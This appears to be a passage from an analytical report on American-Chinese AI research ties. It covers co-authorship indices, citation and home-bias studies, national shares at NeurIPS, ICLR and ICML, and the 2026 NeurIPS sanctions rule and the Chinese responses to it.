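The score corrects for size. In 2021, for example, researchers in Italy wrote 198 AI papers with researchers in France, and those in Tunisia wrote 52. These papers made up about 5% of Italy's international total and almost 15% of Tunisia's, so France matters much more to Tunisian researchers.

The score for the United States and China fell between 2000 and 2021. The actual number of joint papers rose steadily, and the two countries have been each other's most frequent partners since 2008, but the expected number was larger and rose faster. Citations followed the same pattern.

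The scores need careful interpretation because the random networks vary widely. In the formula that Gallo and colleagues used, when two countries are almost certain to have some joint papers, the probability of a given total falls by a constant factor with each additional paper. The standard deviation is then nearly as large as the expected number. If the random networks contain 10,000 joint papers for a pair on average, the standard deviation is also about 10,000, so even a pair that wrote nothing together would score only about −1.

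Two countries counted as having a "significant" tie if their average score for 2017 to 2021 was above 2. By that test, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. Two large countries need roughly three times the expected number of joint papers to score 2, so the lack of a significant tie is weak evidence that American and Chinese researchers avoid each other.

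The widening gap between the observed and expected numbers is better evidence. Gallo and colleagues checked this with two other methods, and both also showed the two countries drawing apart. One adjusts for the variation between random networks, and the other repeatedly swaps links between countries while holding each country's total fixed.

Rivalry between the two governments can't fully explain the divergence. It appears in data that start in 2000, long before the China Initiative or the chip controls, and most of the other large producers of AI research also drifted away from each other over the same period. A large country's researchers can find more partners at home as its field grows, which would explain some of this drift.

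Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and further from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both. A researcher in Toronto or Paris may therefore connect American and Chinese colleagues who never write together, but a count of joint American-Chinese papers would not show that connection.

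The study, published in 2026, covers AI papers only through 2021. Its data extend to 2023 only for papers that cite them. It therefore provides no evidence about joint authorship since the release of ChatGPT or the start of the chip controls.

### Whether joint papers have more impact

AlShebli and colleagues (2024) found that American and Chinese researchers produce more influential AI papers when they work together. They studied about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021, assigned each to the country of its last author, and measured its influence by citations in its first two years.

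A simple comparison would favour joint papers because they have larger teams, and because the last authors of joint Chinese-led papers more often work at leading institutions. AlShebli and colleagues therefore matched each joint paper with non-joint papers from the same year that had the same team size and a last author at the same institution. For example, they would compare a five-author Tsinghua paper from 2018 that had an American co-author with five-author Tsinghua papers from that year that had none.

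Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than their matches throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no advantage in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years. The result held for citations counted over five years instead of two, and for a wider definition of AI that included fields such as computer vision. The advantage was also larger in AI than in any of the seven other areas of computer science examined.

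Selection could also explain the extra citations that joint papers receive. Professors who attract foreign partners may write better papers anyway, and professors may invite foreign colleagues to join only their most promising projects. If so, working together might have added nothing.

AlShebli and colleagues compared joint and domestic papers with the same last author. Joint papers still had a citation advantage, especially in recent years, so the advantage isn't only because better professors have more foreign partners. But the comparison doesn't account for differences between one professor's projects. If a professor at Peking University has ten projects and brings a Stanford colleague into the best two, those two will probably receive more citations even if the colleague contributes very little. Matching papers by last author can't correct for this because no database records how promising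 a project looked at the start.

Joint papers may also get more citations because researchers tend to cite work from their own country, and a joint paper has two home countries. The citation advantage persisted when the analysis excluded citations from American papers for American-led papers and from Chinese papers for Chinese-led papers. However, an American-led paper could still benefit from citations by its Chinese co-author's colleagues in China, which remained in the count. Removing citations from both countries would be a better test.

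Joint papers were more likely than other papers to appear at five leading AI conferences, a measure that doesn't depend on citations. Reviewers at these conferences don't see the authors' names, which makes it harder to attribute the whole advantage to a larger audience. But joint papers may also come from better projects, which reviewers would favour anyway.

American papers also did better with co-authors from Australia, Britain or Canada, although the gain was largest with Chinese co-authors. Chinese papers did even better with partners from India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than with American ones. AlShebli and colleagues suggested that the United States may therefore have more to lose than China from policies that discourage joint work, but they said that this needs further research. Their suggestion holds only if collaboration itself improves the papers. If the advantage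 comes mostly from researchers choosing to collaborate on their best projects, Americans who lost their Chinese partners would still have those projects.

On this evidence, joint AI papers received more citations than similar domestic ones before 2022, but it is unknown how much of the difference came from working together. The study doesn't separate out safety papers, and its data end before the rapid growth of research on large language models.

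### Who writes the joint papers

Many joint papers come from people who have worked in both countries. AlShebli and colleagues identified AI scientists who had published from one country and then started publishing from the other, and compared them with similar scientists who hadn't moved. Among scientists in China, those who had come from the United States had American co-authors on 54% of their later papers, compared with 3% for the others. Among scientists in the United States, those who had come from China had Chinese co-authors on 42% of their papers, compared with 1.5% for the others.

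These connections last. For scientists who moved to China, the rate fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% a decade later, while for those who moved to the United States it rose from 45% to 51%. The study doesn't give these scientists' share of all joint papers, but the difference in rates is so large that joint authorship probably depends heavily on migrants. A fall in migration could therefore reduce the number of joint papers years later, even if existing partners kept working together.

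*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) was written mostly by researchers at Peking University, with others at Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California, the University of Cambridge and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Under ETO's rules, it counts once each as an American-Chinese, a Chinese-British and an American-British paper, regardless of how many authors each country has. AlShebli and colleagues' method would classify it as a Chinese-led paper with American collaborators. ASPI's weighting would give the American-Chinese link much less credit than it would for a paper by two equal teams, because so few of the survey's authors were in the United States.

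*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, has a more even mix of senior researchers from the two countries. Its authors include Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. The first author, Yoshua Bengio, works in Montreal. The paper argues for more safety research and stronger government oversight, and it reports no experiments.

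In the survey, researchers agree on how to describe a field, and in the *Science* article, prominent scientists agree on what governments should do. Researchers could write both without sharing a laboratory, a model or unpublished data. A count of joint papers gives each the same weight as a paper based on a year of shared experiments.

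## Who cites whom

Citations can show ideas moving between the United States and China even where few people write together, because researchers can cite people they have never met in countries they can't visit. Most careful studies of citations between the two countries cover science as a whole or chemistry, and very few deal with AI safety.

### Correcting for size

A country that publishes more papers produces more reference lists and gives other countries more papers to cite. Both effects change citation counts even if researchers' opinion of foreign work stays the same. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) estimates that China's share of the world's AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, though the 2025 figure is provisional. If researchers picked their references at random, the share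 going to Chinese papers would also have risen about sevenfold, with some delay because papers cite older work.

The usual correction divides the citations that researchers actually made by the number they would have made by chance. It works like the collaboration index, except that it has a direction:

citation ratio from A to B = citations from A's papers to B's papers ÷ (all references in A's papers × B's share of the literature)

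Here is an invented example.

| | Chinese papers citing American work | American papers citing Chinese work |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| All references in the citing papers | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Cited country's share of the literature | 25% | 20% |
| Citations expected by chance | 75,000 | 30,000 |
| Citation ratio | 0.80 | 0.67 |

In the raw counts, Chinese researchers cite Americans three times as often as Americans cite them. After the correction, the Chinese ratio is only 1.2 times the American one. Both ratios are below 1, which is normal because researchers often cite work from their own country.

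"Share of the literature" can mean a country's share of papers or its share of all citations. If it means papers, a ratio above 1 may only mean that the cited country does better work. Using citations instead adjusts for quality, but it can also hide unfair treatment. If researchers everywhere overlook Chinese papers, China's share of citations will be small, and an American who also overlooks them will seem to cite them at a normal rate.

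### Citations between cities

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate correction in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*. They took 39.35 million journal articles from all fields of science, published from 2000 to 2022, from the OpenAlex database and assigned them to 3,794 cities in 95 countries. They removed self-citations and kept only cities with at least 50 papers in a year. They worked with cities because comparing whole countries can make the effect of distance look like a national preference.

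For each pair of cities, they modelled the expected number of citations as:

expected citations = α × f(t) × nᵢ × nⱼ × θⱼ × C ÷ d^β

- nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of papers from the citing city and the cited city.
- θⱼ is how readily the cited city's papers attract citations from anywhere.
- d is the distance between the cities, and β is how fast citations fall with distance.
- f(t) allows for age, since citations to a paper rise for a while and then tail off.
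- C is the citing country's preference for the cited country.
- α sets the overall level.

They estimated these quantities separately for each field and year, treating citations as random counts scattered around the expected number. They scaled C so that each country's preferences average to neutral, which is zero on their charts.

Distance affected co-authorship far more than it affected citation. The average distance exponent β was 0.48 for collaboration in 2022 and never rose much above 0.02 for citations. With those values, a city 10,000 kilometres away would supply about a ninth as many joint papers as an otherwise identical city 100 kilometres away, but only about 9% fewer citations.

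Researchers in most countries preferred to cite domestic work, and nearly everyone also favoured American work. Other countries' preference for citing Chinese research rose over the period but remained negative overall, even though they came to favour China over the United States as a partner for joint papers after 2010.

Chinese researchers cited American papers well above the neutral rate, which is the rate that would show no preference. American researchers cited Chinese papers at about the neutral rate. The pattern was similar across disciplines.

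*The dynamically changing publication universe as a reference point* (2018) similarly found that foreign citations in Chinese papers from 2012 went especially to the leading scientific countries. As China published more, papers from those countries gained citations without getting any better.

I find the one-way pattern convincing as a description, but not as evidence of bias.

 

Citation data can't separate θ from C. Suppose researchers in every country cite papers from Chinese cities half as often as the number of those papers would predict. The formula fits equally well if θ is half as large for every Chinese city or if C, the preference for China, is half as large for every country. A lower θ could reflect quality or reputation, while a lower C would suggest national bias. The split between them therefore depends on the assumptions Wu and colleagues built into the estimation. They acknowledge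 that "disparities" may be a better word than "biases" for some of these effects.

The data also contain only journal articles, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The data stop in 2022, before most research on large language models.

### American citations to Chinese chemistry

To find out whether Americans overlook good Chinese papers, researchers have to compare papers of similar quality. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, did this for chemistry, a field in which China is unusually strong. They listed 751 of the most prolific chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China, and collected 78,541 papers with one of these chemists as last author. They counted only citations from papers whose authors all worked at American institutions.

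Across some 658,000 chemistry papers, Chinese papers received 48% fewer American citations than papers from other foreign countries. The gap narrowed to 34% among papers from the same year, since Chinese papers tend to be newer, and to 24% among papers from the same year and journal. Chinese papers by elite chemists received 28% fewer American citations than similar, matched papers from other countries.

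They found that the discount didn't come from Chinese chemists clustering in subfields that Americans rarely cite. Prejudice against Chinese names is also an unlikely cause, because researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China had no similar discount. The discount was half as large for chemists in China who had trained partly in the United States. No other leading chemistry nation had one, and Swiss and German papers received slightly more American citations than expected. According to a summary on the London School of Economics blog, the discount has been stable for two decades.

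The effect of American training suggests that personal contact matters, because people cite work by researchers they know or know of. Wu and colleagues found less support for this. They followed 8,179 researchers who had moved country once and matched them with similar researchers who had not moved. The movers soon wrote mainly with colleagues in their new country, but where their citations came from changed only slightly. Both results can be right, because most of these researchers weren't Chinese chemists, and movers from Britain or Germany may not have been under-cited before they moved.

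It is unclear how far the chemistry result applies to AI safety. Safety researchers often post their papers free online in English, which should make Chinese work easier to find. But the field is young and many of its early networks formed around American and British organisations, so personal contact could matter even more than in chemistry.

### Home bias

Home bias is the tendency to cite work from one's own country more than its share of the literature would predict. In *Paper tiger?* (2025), Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay measured it across 20 fields, using 3.75 million articles from 461 leading English-language journals and about 202 million citations to them between 2000 and 2021. Their formula subtracts a country's share of the world's papers from the share of its citations that come from home:

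home bias = (citations from home ÷ all citations received) − (country's papers ÷ all papers)

China had the largest home bias of any country, at 42.3 percentage points, and the largest in 18 of the 20 fields. Its home bias had risen steadily from 28.5 points for papers published in 2000, while other countries' figures stayed fairly stable.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used about 45 million Web of Science papers published between 1980 and 2025 and assigned each paper to its first author's country. They shuffled the citation links at random ten times. Each paper kept its number of references and citations, and each reference kept its year. In the shuffled networks, a country's home citations depend only on its size and how much its papers are cited.

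Deng and colleagues divided the real rate of domestic citation by the rate in shuffled data. China's ratio was above 1, so Chinese researchers favour domestic work. But the ratio had fallen for about fifteen years and was fairly low among the five countries they compared. They concluded that the growth of Chinese science explains much of the rise in domestic citation.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether figures are subtracted or divided. *Paper tiger?* gives both results for the same countries.

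| Country | Citations from home | Share of world papers | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 |

China has a larger home bias than the United States, whether the bias is measured as a difference or as a ratio. China's is the largest of any country when measured as a difference, but India's and Iran's are much larger than China's when measured as a ratio.

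The trend can also reverse depending on whether you use the difference or the ratio. Suppose a country's share of papers grows from 5% to 30% while its home citations grow from 30% to 60%. The difference rises from 25 points to 30, but the ratio falls from 6 to 2. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because home citations can't exceed 100%, so a country with 30% of the world's papers can't have a ratio above 3.3. A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers are becoming more outward-looking, and a rising difference is weak evidence that they are turning inward.

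Both measures also depend on how often foreign researchers cite a country's papers. If Chinese papers receive 50 citations from China and 50 from abroad, their home share is 50%. If foreign researchers then cite them half as often, the home share rises to 67%, even though Chinese researchers cite them as often as before. The American discount in chemistry would raise China's measured home bias in this way.

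The references in Chinese researchers' own papers are a better measure of the exchange of ideas. Deng and colleagues found that Chinese researchers cite work from their own country at a rising rate, which has passed the domestic citation rates of the other countries studied except the United States and is approaching the American rate.

### Quality, language or incentives

Chinese researchers may cite each other because they lead many fields. If Chinese laboratories produce most of the relevant work on a battery material, a Chinese chemist who cites mostly Chinese papers is citing the best work. Deng and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, because their method corrects for how much a country publishes but not for which fields it publishes in. The figures by field in *Paper tiger?* partly support it. Chinese home bias is especially large in chemistry and materials science,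 and China's share of leading materials science papers grew from 3.9% to 45.2%.

Leadership doesn't explain the early years, though. In 2000 China's home bias was already 28.5 points, but it produced only 1.1% of articles in the leading journals, so Chinese researchers can't have led many fields.

Deng and colleagues also offer evidence that Chinese papers are improving. They looked at whether later researchers cite a paper without citing the older work it built on, which suggests that the paper has replaced its sources. Chinese papers are approaching American ones on this measure, but it doesn't separate domestic from foreign citations, so some of the improvement could come from Chinese researchers citing each other.

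Language has less support as an explanation. *Paper tiger?* found that China's extra home bias barely changed after controlling for distance and for how closely related two countries' languages are. The language control is rather crude, since it doesn't measure what people can read. The cited articles were all in English-language journals, and adding papers published in Chinese, which foreigners rarely cite, would probably increase the measured bias.

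Chinese researchers may cite colleagues and senior figures who influence their grants and promotions, a suggestion Qiu and colleagues take from Tang, Shapira and Youtie's work on nanotechnology. *Paper tiger?* provides one piece of direct evidence for such incentives. In countries with strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic as the paper they cited. This would be expected if people were citing out of courtesy or self-interest, although researchers may also cite nearby colleagues because those are the papers they know. These incentives aren't peculiar to China. Deng and colleagues mention Italy, where domestic citation rose abnormally after the introduction of policies based on citation counts.

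Qiu and colleagues didn't try to separate these causes. Based on their evidence, incentives or personal networks explain the bias in 2000 better than quality does, but quality probably accounts for a growing part of the bias since then.

Qiu and colleagues adjusted each country's citation total by scaling down citations from its own researchers to the number expected from the country's size. This cuts China's total from 16.9 million to just under 10 million and moves it from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. If Chinese researchers cite each other mainly because the work is good, the adjustment lowers China's total too much.

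### Evidence on safety research

Citation data on safety papers are much more limited. ETO found that safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Neither these averages nor the national shares of the most cited safety articles show which countries the citations came from.

Where an article's citations come from could matter a good deal. If a Chinese and an American safety article each had 40 citations and followed the science-wide pattern in *Paper tiger?*, adjusting for home bias would leave the Chinese article with about 23 citations and the American one with about 34. Safety research may not follow that pattern, and a Chinese team working on a problem that mostly Americans study has few domestic papers to cite.

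Gallo and colleagues found a widening shortfall in citations between American and Chinese AI papers. But they added the citations in both directions together, so their result also can't show which side was ignoring the other's work.

One network study does concentrate on safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It divided them into a safety camp, focused on deceptive systems and existential risk, and an ethics camp, focused on present harms and social bias. The network was 83.1% homophilous, meaning most links joined members of the same camp.

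The study compares research communities, not countries, but it suggests how a comparison between countries could mislead. Many Chinese safety papers test for toxic language, bias and conformity with official values, which puts them closer to the ethics community. American alignment researchers might seldom cite these papers because of their topic, just as they seldom cite American work on bias. A fair test would compare citations of Chinese and American papers on the same problem, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

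A test of this kind would also need a rule for papers from companies. Suppose a Chinese alignment paper has 60 references, 36 of them to American work. Some of the 36 will be technical reports for the models the team tested, and citing those is little evidence that the team reads American safety research. The same applies in the other direction. An American team that runs its experiments on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open models, will usually cite Alibaba's report. That is a transfer of technology from China to the United States, but not of safety ideas.

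### What a citation proves

A citation shows at least that someone on the team knew the paper existed, but not that anyone read it, since authors sometimes copy references from other papers. Some citations are a courtesy to a senior colleague or a likely reviewer. Others appear because the researchers trained a model with the paper's method, ran its test questions or tried to improve on its results.

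The sentence around a citation usually shows whether the research depends on the cited paper. An introduction might cite twelve papers to show that alignment "has received growing attention", and all twelve could be replaced without affecting the research. If a team writes in its methods section that it trained its reward model as an earlier paper describes, the research depends on that paper. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia used Anthropic's work in this second way when they set out to improve on Constitutional AI. Wu and colleagues, like most people who count citations, give both kinds equal weight.

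Citation counts could exaggerate the one-way pattern. If Chinese authors cite well-known American papers in their introductions because international reviewers expect it, the counts will overstate how much they learned from those papers. The counts will also understate Chinese influence on American work if American authors use a Chinese technique but cite only the American paper where they learned of it.

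Citations can also fall while a method's use grows, because once a method becomes standard, researchers name it without citing the paper that introduced it. This has begun to happen with RLHF. For now, telling citations that build on earlier work from ceremonial ones requires reading the papers, though Qiu and colleagues hope that AI tools will eventually do this on a large scale.

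## Records of the major machine-learning conferences

Chinese and American machine-learning teams submit their papers to the same few conferences. The three largest general ones are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Language researchers also submit to the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The conferences put accepted papers online, while bibliographic databases miss some of them and add the rest slowly.

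### What the conferences make public

Most of these conferences manage peer review through the website OpenReview. Authors upload a paper, several reviewers score it, and senior researchers called area chairs weigh the reviews. NeurIPS makes accepted papers public along with their reviews. ICLR also leaves rejected submissions online, so an analyst can compare the papers a country's researchers submit with those that are accepted.

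Conference records of authors' affiliations are fairly good because the organisers need them to stop people from reviewing their colleagues' papers. NeurIPS (2026) requires every author to keep an OpenReview profile with current affiliations, and may reject a paper unread if a profile is out of date. But if a student does the work at Tsinghua University and then moves to Stanford, an analyst who reads the profile a few months later may credit the paper to the United States.

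Raw counts are hard to compare across years because the conferences have grown quickly. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

### Chinese and American shares

*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) is AI World's analysis of every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025. AI World is a project that maps the AI industry. The analysis takes affiliations from OpenReview and counts each institution once per paper. A paper with four authors at Tsinghua, one of whom also works for ByteDance, counts once for each institution.

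Tsinghua came first in AI World's ranking, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that Tsinghua's name was on 390 papers, about 7% of the papers at the meeting.

China also overtook the United States in total NeurIPS papers in 2025, according to AI World data reported in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Some of that change may come from the method, because AI World's assessment of the previous year concentrated on "spotlight" and "oral" papers, the small group the organisers rate most highly, while the 2025 analysis covered all papers. American institutions tend to do better in the top group, so adding the other papers would have raised China's share even if nothing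 else had changed.

*AI研究格局巨變*, a Taiwanese news report from 鉅亨網, describes a count of ICLR 2026 papers by the researcher Dmytro Lopushanskyy. He classified 5,356 accepted papers by their authors' institutions and found a clear gap between the two groups.

| ICLR 2026 | Mainland China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 43.7% | 31.9% |
| Oral papers | about 30% | about 40% |

Hong Kong had another 7.7% of the accepted papers. Europe had 5.3%, less than Singapore and South Korea together. These shares add up to about 94%, which leaves about 6% for Canada, Japan and all other countries. If Lopushanskyy had counted each paper in full for every contributing country, the total would be well above 100%. He must have assigned each paper to one country or split the credit, so his percentages aren't comparable with ETO's shares of safety papers.

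According to *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026), published on the Chinese news portal 网易 (NetEase), Chinese papers dominated ICML in July, and Tsinghua and Peking University led the world.

WIRED reports that The Economist found that researchers with a Chinese academic background produced about half of the papers at NeurIPS 2025. That group includes the many Tsinghua graduates who now work at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe researchers from China as among the largest contributors to leading AI work at American companies and universities. The Economist's figure therefore includes a good deal of research that AI World would credit to the United States.

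### Joint papers at NeurIPS

For its article *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, WIRED used an AI coding agent to read the affiliations on NeurIPS papers and find those with authors at both American and Chinese institutions. The count covers all of AI, not just safety.

| | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,497 | 5,290 |
| Joint papers | 134 | 141 |
| Joint share | 2.98% | 2.67% |

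The number of joint papers rose by seven while their share fell. WIRED reasonably called collaboration "fairly constant". If the 2024 share had held, there would have been about 158 joint papers in 2025, 17 more than the agent found. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The two totals may also cover different kinds of paper. The 2025 total counts only main-track papers. KrASIA reports that submissions rose 38% that year, which implies about 15,600 in 2024. If 4,497 of those were accepted, the acceptance rate was 29%, compared with 24.5% in 2025. More likely, the 2024 total includes a separate track, such as the one for datasets and benchmarks. If so, part of the fall in the joint share could come from this difference.

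A joint share below 3% is roughly in line with older figures. If NeurIPS 2025 had the same national shares as ICLR 2026, it had about 1,690 American papers and 2,310 Chinese ones. Its 141 joint papers would be 8% of the American total and 6% of the Chinese total. The National Science Board's corresponding figures for AI papers between 2003 and 2022 were 10% and 5%.

The collaboration index is less encouraging. With those national shares, chance would predict about 740 joint papers, so the index is roughly 0.19, down from the 0.4 to 0.6 implied by the board's data. Most of the drop reflects growth in Chinese output. The index for NeurIPS is rough because its national shares come from another conference.

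The count also depends on the coding agent reading affiliations correctly. If the agent wrongly labeled one in every 200 domestic papers as joint, it would add 26 papers to the 2025 count, nearly four times the change between the two years. If it missed one joint paper in ten, the true figure would be about 157 instead of 141. The agent can attach an affiliation in a small superscript or footnote to the wrong author, and it may treat dual affiliations, Hong Kong and companies with laboratories in both countries inconsistently.

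A person could estimate the error rate in a day or two by checking a random sample of a few hundred papers. Without such a check, WIRED's figures are good evidence that joint papers are a small and fairly stable minority at NeurIPS, but they can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

### American models in Chinese papers

WIRED also looked for American technology in the papers with Chinese authors. The transformer, the network design from Google that underlies nearly all large language models, featured in 292 of them. Llama, a family of models from Meta that anyone can download, was a key element of 106.

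The transformer figure almost certainly understates how many papers used transformers. Tsinghua alone had its name on 390 papers, and most research on language models involves a transformer whether or not the paper mentions it. The agent probably counted only papers that discuss the design prominently. The Llama figure is easier to interpret because researchers normally name the model they used, but the agent had to use a lot of judgement to decide whether Llama was a "key element" of a paper. A team may train Llama further, attack it, or just list it as one of eight models in a table of results.

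If safety researchers in Shanghai and Pittsburgh test their jailbreaks on the same version of an open model such as Llama, each group can check the other's results without any contact. But WIRED's figure doesn't separate safety papers from ones that use Llama for translation or coding.

Research also moves from China to the United States, since Alibaba's Qwen models are popular with American teams. A researcher on the Qwen team led one of the best papers at NeurIPS 2025.

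### Safety papers and workshops

Nobody appears to have published a count of safety papers by country for any of these conferences. *Mind the Gap!* sorted conference papers into safety and ethics but did not break them down by country.

A single meeting would have very few joint American-Chinese safety papers to count. If safety made up 2% of NeurIPS 2025, its share of AI research in ETO's data, the meeting had about 106 safety papers. At the rate of joint papers WIRED found, about three of them would be American-Chinese. Even if safety made up 10% of the meeting, only about 14 joint papers would be expected, and two professors who often write together could change the total noticeably. A useful count would have to pool several meetings over several years.

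A count of safety papers by country would be easier to make from these records than most counts in this field, because titles, abstracts and affiliations are public. An analyst could apply one definition of safety to every country's papers, and could use ICLR's rejected submissions to compare the acceptance rates of Chinese and American safety papers.

Workshops are harder to track. They last about a day and cover a single topic. Researchers often present unfinished work at them, and many workshop papers never enter the main proceedings. AI World and WIRED analysed accepted conference papers, so they would miss most of this work. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting but published no breakdown by country. The organisers' names are public, so anyone could count the safety workshops with organisers from both countries.

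Without counts, commentators rely on impressions. 鉅亨網 claims that Chinese researchers concentrate on technical results while those in Silicon Valley get caught up in philosophical arguments such as AI safety. Its article gives no figures on safety work, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the ninefold rise in frontier safety papers that Concordia AI found in China.

### The 2026 sanctions rule

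On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit in California, published the handbook for that year's meeting. It announced that it could not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions, and it linked to a government search tool for identifying those institutions.

The tool covers several lists with different consequences. Americans may not do any business with people and organisations on the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Other lists impose narrower limits, such as a ban on buying a company's shares. The link therefore appeared to exclude companies such as Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, and anyone who wrote papers with them.

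The foundation argued that American law forbids "services" to sanctioned parties, and that peer review, editing and publishing are services. This is a strict reading. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that in 2004 the Treasury office that administers sanctions took the view that ordinary peer review and copyediting were allowed, although substantially rewriting a sanctioned author's paper might not be. That guidance arose from a dispute over authors in embargoed countries, so the foundation's lawyers may have doubted that it covers dealings with named SDNs.

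Chinese professional bodies responded within days, according to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*.

| Date | Body | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | China Computer Federation (CCF) | Urged researchers not to review for NeurIPS or submit to it, and threatened to drop it from its list of recommended conferences |
| 26 March | Chinese Association of Automation | Made the same appeal and said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list |
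| 27 March | China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) | Stopped taking applications for funds to attend, and refused to recognise 2026 NeurIPS papers in its own programmes |

The CCF's list is influential because Chinese universities use it in promotions and performance reviews. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The CCF had reacted similarly in 2019, when IEEE, an American engineering society, restricted Huawei employees' role in its peer review.

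Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, although she had no tie to any institution on the list. Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois who had reviewed for the conference since 2020, also declined to review, according to Caixin Global. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology* quotes two scientists, Roudi and Zador, who were open to moving such meetings out of the United States.

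NeurIPS reversed its position on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and said that the tool covered far more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. The revised rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars SDNs and anyone whom the foundation "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with one. It allows papers from institutions that the government classes as "Non-SDN", so a company that is only on one of the narrower lists can still submit.

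CAST softened its position a few days later. 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reports that CAST still refused to pay for anyone to attend the 2026 meeting, but left researchers free to submit papers and use other funds. Researchers could apply to have their 2026 papers recognised after an assessment by the relevant national society. CAST would continue to recognise older NeurIPS papers automatically, and it left the rule for 2027 onwards open.

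The lasting formal penalty was small. It covered only CAST's own funding and programmes, and CAST promised not to treat submission as a political or moral question. But in April a Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit, for fear that doing so would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another scientist was still undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different countries and had different constraints. Disputes like this can affect joint papers more than domestic ones, since one reluctant author may be enough to send a paper elsewhere.

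### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

The NeurIPS deadline fell in May, after the reversal, so the submissions reflect whatever distrust remained. NeurIPS described the 477 workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting as a significant increase on 2025. The track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, had about 970 submissions. This total is calculated from NeurIPS's report that it would reject 178 of them, or 18.4%, under its policy on AI-written text (NeurIPS, 2026). Neither figure is broken down by country, so a general rise in submissions could hide a fall in Chinese ones.

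The Chinese results at ICLR and ICML in 2026 don't show the dispute's effect either, because authors submitted those papers before it began. Repeating AI World's analysis on the 2026 papers would be a better test. If the Chinese share fell sharply while the share at the next ICLR jumped, authors had probably moved their work from one conference to the other. A flat share would be harder to interpret, because China's share had been growing and the boycott might have stopped that growth.

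Some evidence suggests that the boycott was far from complete. The 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, and one of the six invited speakers in Sydney is Liu Tieyan, head of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. He is the first person to give an invited talk at the main NeurIPS venue while working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). Liu had spent more than twenty years at Microsoft Research, so his invitation is also a product of older ties between the two countries.

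Submissions to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) offer a partial comparison. The CCF lowered the conference's grade from A to B, but Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60% of the total. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, concludes that the CCF's grades matter less than people think. But it doesn't give the Chinese total for the previous year, so the downgrade may still have reduced submissions. Submitting to a downgraded conference also carries much less political risk than ignoring a call for a boycott.

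### Visas and split venues

Authorship records don't show who travelled to a conference, and attendance figures are much less detailed. KrASIA reports that about 25,000 people attended NeurIPS 2025, more than six times as many as in 2015, but that total isn't broken down by country.

IJCAI 2026, held in Bremen in August, published registrations by country. China had 669, or 26% of the total, and Germany had 667. But 雷峰网's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls than the figure suggested. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the shortfall to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who refused many applicants.

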